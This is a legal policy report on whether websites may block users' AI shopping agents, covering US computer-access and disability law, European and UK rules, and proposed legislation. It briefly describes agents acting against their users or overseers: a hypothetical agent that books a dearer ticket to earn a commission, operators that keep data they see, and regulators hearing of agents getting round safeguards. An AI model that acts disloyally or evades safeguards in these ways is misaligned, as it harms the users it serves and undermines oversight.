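Trespass therefore suits the problem better than the CFAA does. Liability depends on how much harm a visitor causes to the site's computers, so trespass can cover a scraper that copies a whole catalogue without covering an assistant that buys groceries. But trespass is slow and expensive to prove, so a shop that wants to stop a scraper the same day will use a firewall.

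Ropes & Gray also mentions unfair competition claims, and the panel expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law for the Assistant's actions. Goldman recalls Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007), in which Ticketmaster won on several theories against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through its own IP addresses to avoid blocks. As far as the evidence before the panel showed, Perplexity does less than that for its users. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a company does for its users, and warns that the company becomes responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line."

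### Liability may move to users

If the blind shopper, and not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, the shopper may also be breaking Amazon's rules. Amazon already tells people who use Muse, in a notice, that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Customers seem unlikely to face criminal liability for using an agent in their own accounts. They are entitled to enter those accounts, and under Van Buren, using an account in a way the site's owner dislikes doesn't make the entry unauthorised. The panel's concern about criminalising ordinary shoppers also suggests that judges would resist prosecuting them, though it doesn't give them immunity. The law is less clear if Amazon closes an account and the customer uses an agent to get back in.

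For customers, breach of contract is a more realistic risk than liability under computer access law. Amazon has little to gain from suing someone over a small purchase, but it can close their account without going to court. The customer could lose saved addresses, purchased films and access to what may be the only shop they can use. A disabled customer might have a claim under disability law, but would have to bring it after losing the account.

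Goldman sees a wider danger in letting sites use private terms to control how people browse. If every site could set its own conditions on software, people would have to check for permission before each visit or risk an unexpected legal claim. Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't back a site owner's wishes when the owner has stated them clearly, as Amazon did, and doubts there is an easy answer.

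An agent's operator is in a better position than its users to know which sites forbid the agent. Amazon had objected to Perplexity in writing, while most Comet users have probably never read Amazon's Conditions of Use. Comet could warn shoppers before the Assistant enters an Amazon account, read the warning aloud to those who need it, and let them decide whether the help is worth the risk to the account.

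## Disability law and blocked assistive agents

Computer access law allows a shop to refuse an agent, but disability law might prohibit this if it keeps a disabled customer from shopping. In the United States, that customer would probably sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on whether blocking a disabled person's AI agent violates the ADA, so a lawyer would have to build the claim from an important case about a golf cart and others about screen readers.

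### When the ADA reaches a website

Title III of the ADA covers "public accommodations", meaning businesses and nonprofits that are open to the public and fall into a category the law lists, such as restaurants, shops and travel services. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had physical premises in mind when it wrote the list, so courts have had to work out how Title III applies to websites.

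In National Federation of the Blind v. Target, filed in February 2006, blind customers complained that their screen readers couldn't make sense of Target's website. Target replied that the ADA covered its stores but not its website. Later that year, a federal trial court in California let the case continue, but only over website faults that kept blind people from enjoying what the physical stores offered. Target settled in August 2008, before any final ruling, but the 2006 decision gave later courts the idea of a "nexus", or link, between a website and a physical place.

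In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2019), Guillermo Robles, who is blind, couldn't order a pizza on Domino's website or app with his screen reader. The Ninth Circuit held that the ADA applied because faults in the website and app kept him from the goods of Domino's restaurants, and it called their link to the restaurants "critical", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision in Domino's Website Accessibility Action* (2019). In 2021 the trial court awarded Robles $4,000 under a California civil rights law, and the parties later settled, according to the Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *The Robles v. Domino's Settlement (And Why It Matters)*.

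In Gil v. Winn-Dixie, a legally blind customer sued a supermarket chain whose website didn't work with his screen reader. In June 2017 a federal court in Florida ordered the chain to improve the site over three years. A divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision in April 2021, holding that websites are not places of public accommodation and rejecting the nexus test, as Crowell & Moring's *Website Wars* explains. The court vacated its own opinion in December 2021. Biddle (2022), in *Eleventh Circuit Vacates Opinion Holding that Websites Are Not ADA "Public Accommodations"*, reports that the court dismissed the appeal as moot. The order against Winn-Dixie had expired in 2020, so there was nothing left to decide when the panel ruled. The vacated opinion is not binding, but the court didn't reject its reasoning, which Nelson Mullins still considers instructive in *The Legal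 Landscape of Website Accessibility ADA Claims*.

Whether the ADA covers a site that blocks an agent therefore depends on where the customer sues. The table applies the division of the federal appeals courts in Perkins Coie's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates Ruling Websites Are Not Public Accommodations Under ADA*:

| Site | Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits | First and Seventh Circuits | Eleventh Circuit |
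|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket with stores | Covered if the block affects access to what the stores offer | Covered | Unsettled |
| Shop that exists only online | Not covered | Covered | Unsettled |

Trial courts in the Second Circuit disagree about whether the ADA applies to online sales. In *Andrews v. Blick Art Materials, LLC*, a federal court in New York applied it to an art supplier's online sales. Because courts differ, a blind customer in Boston may have a claim against an online shop that a blind customer in Los Angeles would not have. In *Lessons from the Pandemic*, Grant asks Congress to end the confusion by adding to the ADA a title on digital access.

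Website accessibility lawsuits are common but rarely produce rulings that could guide a case about agents. The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) counts 160 new federal cases that month. Of the 92 complaints it reviewed in depth, 96% alleged that a site didn't work with a screen reader. Most cases settle early because litigation usually costs a business far more than settlement, according to Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*. No published decision seems to be based on an inaccessible CAPTCHA alone, though a dispute over one could have settled quietly.

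### The delayed rule for state and local government

Title II of the ADA covers the services of state and local governments, so a resident who can't use a county's benefits website doesn't have to prove that the site is linked to a physical building. In April 2024 the Justice Department adopted a rule that requires these governments' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Governments with populations of 50,000 or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028.

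The Department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments, and noted that generative AI can't yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It estimated that the delay would save governments $2.775 billion over ten years but couldn't calculate what disabled people would lose. It also plans further rulemaking on the rule's substance, so both the requirements and the dates could change again.

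The National Federation of the Blind sued on 21 May 2026. It argues that the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had delayed a similar rule for organisations it funds, acted arbitrarily and skipped legally required public comment (Jenkins and Vu, 2026). The Federation has asked the court to decide the case without a trial. The case was still pending on 10 November, according to *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for government lawyers.

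Governments still have to make their online services accessible in the meantime, because the duty comes from the ADA itself. But even full compliance with the rule wouldn't guarantee access for agents. WCAG 2.1 allows CAPTCHAs on the same terms as the current version and lacks the newer criterion on login puzzles, so a county could still put a CAPTCHA in front of its benefits website. As quoted by ADA Compliance Pros, the rule defines web content as something communicated "by means of a user agent". This wording implies that people use software to read the web, but it doesn't specify which software a county must admit.

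### Building the claim

Suppose the blind shopper lives in California, where the grocery shop has stores, and the shop's filter blocks the assistant in the shopper's browser. Robles probably covers the shop, because the block affects access to groceries that its stores sell.

The shopper then has to show unequal treatment. The ADA applies even to neutral rules, so the shop doesn't have a complete defence just because it blocks everyone's agents and has nothing against blind people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act in Cyberspace* describes the duty to make "reasonable modifications in policies, practices, or procedures" when disabled customers need them. The ADA also restricts eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the business needs those criteria to provide its service. A test that requires customers to prove they aren't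 using software could be such a criterion.

The modification would be to admit the agent. For example, the shopper could ask the shop to let an agent logged in to the shopper's account load up to 100 pages an hour and place orders the shopper has approved. ADA regulations don't generally require businesses to supply personal devices such as wheelchairs or glasses, so the shop wouldn't have to provide an agent. But the shopper already has one and is asking only to use it. The Ninth Circuit's view of Comet's Assistant as a tool, in the Amazon case, supports comparing the agent to a personal device.

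The leading case on modifications is PGA Tour v. Martin (2001). Casey Martin, a professional golfer, couldn't walk a full course because of a circulatory disorder in one leg. He asked to ride in a cart, but the Tour required players to walk. The Supreme Court asked whether the change was reasonable, whether Martin needed it, and whether it would fundamentally alter the competition. The Tour disputed only the last point, and the Court ruled for Martin.

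The Court reasoned that golf is about hitting shots, not walking between them. The Tour argued that walking tires players and so affects their scores, but an expert had estimated that walking a round uses only about 500 calories. Martin also got more tired riding in a cart than his competitors did walking. The Court insisted on looking at his circumstances instead of assuming that a rule must be essential because it applied to everyone.

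A shopper who sued over a blocked agent would have to prove more than Martin did, since the shop would dispute all three points. Winning might also bring little money, because private plaintiffs can get a court order and legal fees under Title III but not damages. A state law such as California's may allow some damages.

### Fundamental alteration, burden and safety

Under Martin, a change can be a fundamental alteration if it affects something so essential that it would be unacceptable even if everyone benefited, or if it gives the disabled person an unfair advantage. Admitting an agent to a grocery website does neither, because the shop still sells the same goods at the same prices. An online chess tournament would have a much better defence for refusing an agent that chose a player's moves.

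Concert tickets are a harder case because seats are limited, and an agent that checks out in two seconds gives its user an advantage over people who need a minute. The ticket seller could remove that advantage by making everyone wait in a queue and letting agents fill in only the forms. A disabled user would struggle to argue that disability law requires more than that. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment that Disney didn't have to let an autistic visitor skip its usual waits for rides.

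Dissenting in Martin, Justice Scalia argued that the rules of a game are arbitrary and that judges can't tell which ones are essential. A shop could similarly argue that it has chosen to sell only to people who operate its site themselves. That argument would be difficult to make under the majority's approach, because a court would ask what the shop is for. Looking at sponsored products probably isn't essential to buying groceries, and a blind customer who uses a screen reader already skips many of them. A news site that depends on advertising would have a stronger argument, at least if it could show that agents threatened its income.

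Undue burden means significant difficulty or expense, judged partly by what the business can afford. It is a defence to the ADA's separate duty to provide auxiliary aids, such as screen-reader-compatible text. In a claim about modifying a policy, cost matters mainly to whether the change is reasonable. A business can't tell which users of an assistant are disabled, so it may have to admit all of them. Suppose 2,000 of a supermarket chain's customers use the assistant, 300 of them are disabled, and each of the 2,000 loads 40 pages a week. If the chain admitted them all, it would serve 80,000 pages a week, or about one every eight seconds. That is a small load for a supermarket chain, but a village shop that can't configure its hosting company's bot filter could reasonably object to the work involved.

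Safety is a more serious objection where agents handle money. ADA regulations allow safety requirements only if they are based on actual risks, not speculation. A bank that finds thieves using a particular cloud agent to test stolen passwords has evidence of a risk. A shop that blocks all software because "bots commit fraud" has much less evidence. Even the bank would have to explain why a confirmation on the customer's phone wouldn't be enough. The ADA's direct threat defence doesn't fit well because it concerns the health or safety of other people, so it wouldn't let a shop exclude a blind customer's agent to protect the customer from the agent's mistakes.

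### If the site already works with a screen reader

The shopper's claim is weakest if the grocery site works with a screen reader, because the shop can then argue that the shopper prefers the agent but doesn't need it. A business may generally choose any effective auxiliary aid, even if the customer would prefer another, so a site that works with a screen reader may be enough.

The shopper could reply by citing Baughman v. Walt Disney World (2012), about a woman with limited mobility who wanted to use a Segway at Disneyland. Disney said she could use a wheelchair or scooter instead. The Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that a modification is "necessary" only if the customer can't get in without it, and said disabled visitors should have an experience like other visitors'. It didn't decide whether Disney had to admit the Segway. Suppose a sighted customer finishes the weekly shop in ten minutes,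 while a blind customer needs an hour with a screen reader but twelve minutes with an agent. The blind customer would have a reasonable argument under Baughman, though other courts may read "necessary" more strictly.

The shopper would also need evidence that the agent works. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 blind and low-vision people completed tasks more successfully with a conversational browsing system than with screen readers. The system was a research prototype, so the result is only indirect evidence about a commercial assistant. The article also describes a three-week study of eight blind people using an agent in 12 applications, in which GPT-5 succeeded at 52.5% of the commands tested. The shop's lawyer would cite that figure, though the shopper could respond with a newer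 model's results on the shop's own site.

An inaccessible site doesn't necessarily strengthen the shopper's claim that the shop must admit their agent. If the site's buttons have no labels, the shopper has an ordinary accessibility case, and a court will probably order the shop to label them without deciding whether it must admit agents. The shop probably can't avoid that order by pointing to the agent, since AI tools don't reduce a site's legal risk, as UsableNet's *AI Will Be a Win for Blind Users* argues.

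People with disabilities that screen readers don't address may have stronger claims. A man with severe tremors might be able to read every label on a well-built page but still need fifty painful movements to fill a shopping basket. If an agent would spare him most of those movements, the shop can't defend blocking the agent by showing that its site works with a screen reader. It might argue that he could use voice control instead, and the case would then depend on whether voice control works well enough for him.

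The shop may also offer a telephone line. In Robles, the trial court found Domino's phone line inadequate after Robles had waited more than 45 minutes at least twice. A recent voting case also helps customers who don't want to depend on other people. *Federal Court Rules California Vote-by-Mail Program Discriminates Against Class of Voters* (Maccarone, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court found California had violated the ADA by forcing voters with print disabilities to rely on others to return their ballots. Voting has special protections, and a court may be less concerned about someone needing help with groceries. But the ruling weakens a county's argument that someone whose agent is blocked from its benefits website can ask a relative for help.

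### The service-dog comparison

US law on service dogs is an attractive model for assistive agents because it requires businesses to admit the dogs even where pets are banned. If it isn't obvious what the dog does, staff may ask only whether the customer needs it because of a disability and what task it has been trained to perform. They can't ask about the disability itself, demand a certificate, or charge a fee for the dog. People may train their own dogs, which have the same legal status as dogs from a large training school.

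A similar rule for agents would protect privacy and help people who build their own. It would also let sites deal with bad behaviour. A restaurant can remove a dog that is out of control if the owner doesn't correct it, but must still offer to serve the owner without the dog. An online shop could likewise stop an agent that reloads the same page a thousand times, but keep the customer's account open.

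The comparison with service dogs fails mainly because software is so easy to copy. Someone who lies about a pet gets one dog into one restaurant, while a scraper could answer "yes, for a disability" at ten thousand online shops in an hour. The questions are also more intrusive online, because a website can store the answer with the customer's name and address, while a waiter will probably forget it. An agent, unlike a dog, may also send the information it handles to a company with its own interests.

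The ban on demanding papers for service dogs also doesn't settle whether a site may require agents to sign their requests. A certificate would show that a dog had special training, but a Web Bot Auth signature only identifies an agent's operator. The signature is closer to a dog licence, which many cities require for all dogs, including service dogs. A site that required one from every agent wouldn't be asking who is disabled, but it could still exclude people who run their own agents and can't easily sign requests. The service-animal rules cover only dogs and, in some situations, miniature horses, so a court couldn't extend them to software without effectively writing a new rule.

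### What copyright exemptions allow

Copyright law allows some copying for assistive uses. HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, scanned millions of books and gave people with certified print disabilities access to the full text, which they could enlarge or have read aloud. In Authors Guild v. HathiTrust (2014), the Second Circuit held that this was fair use. It considered access for print-disabled readers a valid purpose and noted that publishers largely ignored the market for accessible books.

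Section 1201 of US copyright law bans people from bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Since 2003 these have covered e-books whose locks interfere with screen readers or reading aloud. The recent version requires that the reader obtained the book lawfully and that the rights owner receives the ordinary price where appropriate. This suggests that rules for agents could sensibly make an exception to a general ban for assistive use without making the product free.

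But these rules protect readers who already have access to a copy. They don't require a publisher to send one, but the blind shopper needs the grocery shop to keep answering requests. HathiTrust also relied on certification of disabilities, a kind of paperwork that the service-dog rules forbid requiring. Accepting certificates would make false claims harder for scrapers but would require disabled shoppers to disclose private information to use tools others use anonymously.

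Section 1201 could even be a risk for agents. In Ticketmaster v. RMG, the court treated a CAPTCHA as a kind of digital lock. The e-book exemption might cover a blind reader whose agent gets past a CAPTCHA to open an article the reader has paid for, but that interpretation is untested, and the exemption doesn't cover shopping basket pages. It also excuses only getting past a lock, not supplying tools to do so, so the company that built the agent could be breaking the law even if the reader wasn't.

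### Europe and the United Kingdom

The American argument about physical premises largely does not arise under the European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025 to services including online shops, consumer banking, e-books and parts of passenger transport. A railway that sells tickets from Cologne to Brussels must apply the same four principles as WCAG to its website. Online shops must also apply them to their identification, security and payment functions, which seems to cover a CAPTCHA at checkout. The Act's definition of assistive technology includes software and services, so an agent that a disabled person uses to shop could easily fit it.

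But the Act requires services to be accessible, which doesn't mean they must admit every assistive tool. A railway whose site works well by keyboard, voice and screen reader could argue that it complies even though it blocks agents. It could also argue that admitting them would fundamentally alter its service or impose a disproportionate burden. A business that relies on either exception must generally assess whether it applies and keep a record, which could expose a block that nobody had thought about. Service businesses with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt. Each country's authorities enforce the Act under national law, so the same block could lead to different results in Germany and Belgium.

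UK law may suit the blocked user better. The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and "substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. A rule against automated visitors is clearly a practice. A man with tremors could argue that filling a basket by hand takes him more effort than it takes most customers. He wouldn't first have to prove that he can't shop at all. In Roads v Central Trains (2004), decided under an earlier law, the Court of Appeal said the aim was to give disabled people access as close as reasonably possible to what the public normally gets. It held that the railway company had to provide a taxi for a wheelchair user who couldn't reach the other platform.

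The duty is also anticipatory, so providers have to think about disabled customers before one complains. A shop that tests its bot filter only with people who use a mouse is taking a legal risk. The shop doesn't have to change the fundamental nature of its service, and a court would consider cost, practicality and whether the shop already offers something that works as well. No reported UK case appears to have applied the duty to an AI agent. If a court did require a shop to admit one as a reasonable adjustment, the shop couldn't pass the cost on to the disabled customer. The Act is unclear on whether the shop could charge the agent's operator instead.

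## Rules that would admit users' agents

A disabled customer who sues over a blocked agent has to show why the agent is necessary, and winning may gain access to only one site. Legislators could decide in advance when sites must admit users' agents, whether or not the users are disabled. They could require large platforms to admit registered agents, set general principles for regulators and courts to apply, license the firms that may enter customers' accounts, or ban harmful conduct regardless of the tool a visitor uses. In the American versions, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, would do most of the work.

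| Design | Who decides | What they check | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on large platforms (AI AGENT Act, a US bill) | The platform, then the FTC on appeal | The operator's registration, the agent's security, the user's consent | Fines for either side, and operators can lose their registration |
| General principles (an academic proposal) | Regulators and courts, after a complaint | Whether the user authorised the agent, and whether a block answers a real risk | Under present US law, usually an order to stop |
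| Licensed access (European payment law) | A financial regulator, before the firm starts work | The firm's licence and the customer's consent | Compensation, and loss of the licence |
| Rules on conduct (US BOTS Act) | The FTC or a state, after the event | What the visitor did | Civil penalties |

### A duty on large platforms

The AI AGENT Act would make companies such as Amazon admit agents that they now block. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The draft (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026) covers platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The introduced bill, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it, has the same main parts.

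The threshold spares a village shop the cost of building anything for agents, but it also lets most websites block them, probably including the railway and the grocery shop in this report's examples. A county's benefits website would fall outside the draft however many people used it, because the draft applies to consumer-facing communications, retail and information services. The draft does list personal finance, so the largest banks would probably have to admit agents.

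A covered platform would have to maintain an interface through which agents can shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". An operator would register with the FTC before its agent used the interface. Under the draft, the FTC could accept an operator's self-attestation of compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. To justify registration, Warner's office points in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* to the Facebook quiz app that collected people's data for Cambridge Analytica.

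The agent would owe its user duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. It would have to follow the user's directions, take reasonable care, keep records of its actions, and avoid profiting at the user's expense. It couldn't use the user's data for advertising or pass its authority to another company's agent without express permission. No contract could waive these duties. An agent that bought a 59-euro train ticket instead of a 31-euro one to earn a commission would violate these duties, even if its delegation credential allowed any ticket under 60 euros. Commissions would still be legal as long as the agent put the user's interests first.

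A platform could refuse an agent if its operator hadn't registered, if the agent repeatedly helped with fraud or other malicious activity, or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse one that failed the platform's own privacy and security standards. The platform would have to file those standards with the FTC, explain each refusal and give the operator a provisional 14 days to fix the problem. The operator could appeal, but the agent could stay locked out during the appeal. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a small operator might lose its customers before winning.

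Platforms could also limit how often agents make requests and charge for the excess, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of serving them. Lost advertising revenue isn't obviously a cost of providing access, so a platform would have trouble charging for it.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that steer a user's own browser, as the blind shopper's assistant does. It is written for agents that enter by a separate "door". Amazon could keep blocking the assistant on its ordinary pages, and the assistant's maker would have to connect it to each platform's interface to gain any protection. That might make the assistant more reliable, but the shopper could no longer count on it to do everything the website allows.

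The draft bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands its user and books a hotel much more expensive than the user expected. It would have a group of federal agencies propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government, which leaves out the user's loss on the hotel.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) compares the bill to the 1968 Carterfone decision, which made US telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network. But Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent is loyal to its user. Agents can't reliably explain their reasoning, and when several work together it can be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result. A user's interests are also hard to define. If an agent picks expensive shoes, it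 may have wrongly guessed that the user cares about style, or it may be favouring a seller.

These are good reasons to expect few successful cases over subtle disloyalty. They are weaker as objections to the record-keeping duty, because the draft requires records of an agent's actions and doesn't mention why it took them. A log that showed both train fares would give the passenger enough to complain.

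Goodman's political objection may be harder to fix. In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, and Goodman thinks the registration system may depend on more independence than the agency now has. An administration could favour one company's agents or delay another's. Goodman also notes that the bill focuses on commerce, so platforms could still favour themselves in other ways, such as in which messages they promote. Europe's experience with a similar duty in the Digital Markets Act suggests that Apple and Meta would resist.

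According to the U.S. Senate record, Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It doesn't appear to have moved since. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

### Three principles and existing consumer law

Pattison and colleagues propose a principle of delegation, under which someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Their transparency principle would require sites to disclose which agents they block and why, and would require agents to identify themselves and the people they serve. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. Under the principle of proportional restriction, a site could limit agents only when doing so addresses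 a concrete risk.

One proposal borrows a proportionality test from constitutional law. A restriction must advance its stated aim, it must be the mildest measure that would achieve that aim, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. Suppose a shop blocks every agent because thieves use some of them to test stolen cards. The block reduces card testing, so it passes the first step. It probably fails the second, because the shop could let agents browse and ask customers to confirm payments on their phones.

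Server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy would all be legitimate grounds for restrictions. So would keeping some places, such as support groups, for humans. Protecting a company's market position wouldn't be a legitimate ground, and protecting its advertising might not be either, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

A site can reasonably stop customers from lending an account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. Pattison and colleagues reply that an AI agent would never have been a paying customer and gains nothing from the visit. They are right about the software, but an operator that keeps the prices it sees does gain, which weakens the argument for delegation. They would treat keeping the prices as a breach of the user's instructions, though a site couldn't detect it.

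Part of this wouldn't need a new law. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, so a subscription service that advertises full access while secretly slowing customers' agents might be breaking it. The FTC could also call a block unfair if it caused consumers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. Antitrust law might apply if a platform redesigned its pages only to break rival agents. In C.R. Bard v. M3 Systems (1998), a court held a company liable for changing its biopsy gun so that competitors' needles no longer fit.

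Existing law would mostly lead companies to disclose that they block users' agents, rather than to admit them. Amazon tells customers openly that it doesn't allow Muse, so a deception claim over that block would probably fail. An unfairness claim would also be hard because many shoppers can go elsewhere, though a blind shopper who can use only one shop has a better argument. For a first offence of either kind, the FTC can usually order a company to stop but can't fine it. Pattison and colleagues accept that the agency can't declare a right of access on its own, since appeals courts have recently struck down some of its major rules. US antitrust law generally doesn't make companies help their competitors either. Pattison and colleagues therefore look to Congress and the states, and consider disclosure the most plausible requirement to start with.

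They also answer several objections. Platforms have told them that an agent handling one query may create 20 times as much traffic as a person. Proportional restriction would let a site limit or charge such agents, which is a fair answer if the site can measure the load. They say sites could guard against training-data scrapers posing as users' agents by blocking any agent that doesn't identify itself and its user. This helps only if the proof of identity is hard to fake or rent.

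Some companies object that they own their servers and don't have to serve anyone's software. Pattison and colleagues point to screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a site and its user and which the law has long protected. The comparison fits an assistant that reads pages aloud better than an agent that writes them. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles, and volunteers banned it. Hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who review changes, and the three principles would let Wikipedia keep them out.

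### Licensed firms and bank accounts

Banks faced an early version of this dispute. In the 2000s, payment and budgeting companies began asking customers for their online banking passwords, logging in as them, and copying the data on the page, a method called screen scraping. German banks' terms forbade customers to share their login codes, which the banks said was for security. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that those terms unlawfully hindered rival payment services.

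The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, replaced that dispute with a licensing system. A firm that wants to start payments from customers' accounts needs authorisation from a national regulator, €50,000 in initial capital, and insurance or a similar guarantee. A firm that only reads accounts must register and have insurance. Both kinds of firm identify themselves to the bank with a digital certificate, and the customer consents to the access. The bank can't demand a contract first. It can refuse a firm only for documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator.

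The detailed rules, in force since September 2019, ended anonymous screen scraping but still allow some use of the customer's login page. A bank can build a separate interface for licensed firms or let them identify themselves on the ordinary one. If it builds a separate interface, it must generally keep the ordinary one available as a fallback, unless its regulator grants an exemption. European banking regulators had wanted to end scraping altogether, but payment firms feared that banks would offer them only a broken interface.

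They had reason to worry, because interfaces differed from bank to bank and often failed. Some banks made customers prove their identity twice or type in long account numbers, and the European Banking Authority said in 2020 that such obstacles could break the rules. Banks had little reason to do better, since they earned nothing from the access. Britain had fewer problems with incompatible systems because its competition authority made the nine largest banks adopt a common standard. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a replacement law intended to improve the interfaces and remove obstacles.

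The European system specifies who refunds a customer for an unauthorised payment, which Warner's bill leaves open. If a thief makes a payment through a licensed firm, the bank refunds the customer, who doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The bank can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. It is less clear how this would apply to a customer who authorised an agent that then bought the wrong quantity.

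The United States has struggled to put its law on bank data into effect. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have made banks share data free of charge with firms their customers had authorised. Banks sued the same day. In 2025 the Bureau called the rule unlawful, then began rewriting it. It asked the public who should count as a representative and whether banks could charge. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule until it finished the rewrite.

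By the end of 2025, private contracts were filling the gap. JPMorgan Chase had paid agreements with the data companies behind more than 95% of the requests it received from outside apps. CNBC had earlier reported on an internal memo in which the bank counted 1.89 billion such requests in one month and attributed only 13% to customers' own transactions. JPMorgan had an interest in making the traffic look wasteful, but the figures suggest that software with a customer's consent can make far more requests than the customer would notice.

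### Rules about conduct

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, known as the BOTS Act, prohibits getting around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also bans people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the scheme or should have known about it. Despite its name, the Act doesn't ban bots. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

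An FTC case from August 2025 shows why it helps to leave the tool out of the definition. The agency accused a Maryland broker, Key Investment Group, of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. Each account bought fewer than six on average, so checking the accounts separately would have found nothing wrong. The company denied using bots, but that isn't necessarily a defence under the Act, because employees buying tickets by hand can also evade a limit.

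Enforcement has been rare. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the Act passed, against three New York brokers. They agreed to penalties of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. Sellers may not want strict enforcement. The FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company in September 2025, alleging that the companies tolerated brokers who broke the limits because the companies earned fees on the resales.

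The Act can also apply to legitimate buyers. If a CAPTCHA protects the queue for a concert and a blind fan's assistant solves it to buy one ticket, the assistant has arguably got around a control that maintains the queue. The Act makes an exception for security research but none for disabled buyers. A better rule would require proof that the buyer exceeded the ticket limit or jumped the queue, which would protect a fan who waited in line and bought one ticket.

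### The UK regulator's questions

Agents can also do harm through the data they handle after a site admits them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, ran a call for evidence on this from 8 October to 20 November 2026. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the ICO had also contacted several developers after hearing of agents getting round safeguards. The ICO's director of technology regulation said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

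The call contains 30 requests on six themes, according to Rijo (2026), *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. The ICO asks how companies keep each user's data separate and whether they keep tamper-evident logs of which agent took each action. It also requests examples of the summaries users get after a task, and asks what developers should tell the businesses that use their agents so that everyone knows who is legally responsible. The last question matters for an assistant like Comet's, which sends screenshots to its maker's servers, because a screenshot of an order page could include a friend's address as well as the shopper's.

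The call isn't binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The code is unlikely to create wholly new duties. The ICO concluded in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its November report on online advertising, that AI agents don't create a new set of data protection requirements in that field and that a company can't shift its responsibility to an agent. The call's six themes concern how agents treat personal data, so the code probably won't make any site admit an agent. It could still help honest operators, because a shop would have less reason to fear an agent whose operator had to keep reliable logs.

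### Four visitors at one shop

Suppose four visitors come to an online shop with 60 million US customers. The first is the blind shopper's browser assistant. The second is a cloud agent that checks the price of a camera for its user every minute. The third is a non-profit archive's crawler, which slowly copies public pages. The fourth is a reseller with 50 valid accounts who wants 100 games consoles, although the shop's limit is two per person.

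A fair rule would admit the assistant, limit the price checker to perhaps one visit an hour, let the archive copy public pages at a modest pace, and stop the reseller from buying more than two consoles. Some shops would disagree with letting the archive in. The table assumes that legislators have extended the payment rules and the BOTS Act to ordinary shops.

| Visitor | Duty on large platforms | General principles | Licensed access | Rules on conduct |
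|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind shopper's assistant | Admitted by the separate interface if its maker registers, but not protected in the browser | Admitted if it shows that a user authorised it | Admitted only if its maker has a licence | Legal, but the shop may block it |
| Price checker | Admitted, with a limit or a fee | Admitted, with a limit | Four checks a day unless the shop agrees to more | Legal unless the rule covers server load |
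| Archive crawler | No right to enter | Probably no right to enter | No right to enter | Legal, but the shop may block it |
| Reseller | Wrongly admitted unless the shop can show fraud | Stopped if the shop can link the accounts | Wrongly admitted | Banned, but likely to get the consoles first |

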